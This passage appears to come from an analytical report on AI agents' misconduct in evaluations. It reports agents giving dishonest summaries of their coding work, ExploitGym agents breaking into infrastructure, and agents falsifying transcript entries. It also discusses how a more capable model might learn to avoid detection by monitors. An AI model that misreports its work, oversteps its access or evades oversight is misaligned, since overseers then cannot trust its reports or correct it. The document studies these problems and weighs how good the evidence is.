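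How often agents give dishonest summaries of their work seems to depend heavily on the model. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6 per cent of cases, against 65.2 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. These percentages are hard to apply to everyday use without knowing how many summaries Anthropic tested and how it chose the tasks. A dishonest summary also doesn't necessarily hide unfinished work, because the agent may have finished the job by a method that the summary conceals.

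Developers try to stop their models from finishing too soon. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.5 as checking its work and said it "keeps going until it's done". Read literally, this describes a satisficer with a demanding standard. That could be a good design if the agent and the user mean the same thing by "done", but it gives the agent no honest way to stop when a task is impossible. Both kinds of failure might become rarer if training also rewarded agents for reporting that they could not finish.

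### Selected cases and inferred motives

Alarming cases are more likely to be reported than ordinary ones. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents on ExploitGym. If that means at least 20,000, the 1200 on the main message board were at most 6 per cent of them. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts it gave the investigators by searching for agents that had used the board, so the investigators did not study the other agents in the same way. Early stopping probably goes unreported even more often, because an agent that does too little attracts less attention than one that wipes the wrong computer.

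The ExploitGym agents also ran without the safeguards and instructions that OpenAI gives its products. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software from its coding product, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments. How far an agent goes therefore depends partly on its instructions, and how often a model oversteps in an evaluation without safeguards is a poor guide to how often it would do so in use.

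Much of the record comes from companies reporting on their own products. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) that Claude Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties". Outside evaluators also depend on the companies. OpenAI had to approve METR's June post before publication, though METR stated that this did not change its conclusions. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stood by their findings but acknowledged that they had made some editorial choices to help keep companies willing to invite investigators. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

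The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, and had no time to check its table of motives in detail. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, though the falsifications the researchers found were small tests.

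Even an accurate transcript shows only the reasons an agent wrote down, which may not be what determined its behaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because a model that hid little probably wasn't hiding something worse. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. By the same reasoning, a fall in reported cheating would be weak evidence that agents had started settling for honest work that was good enough.
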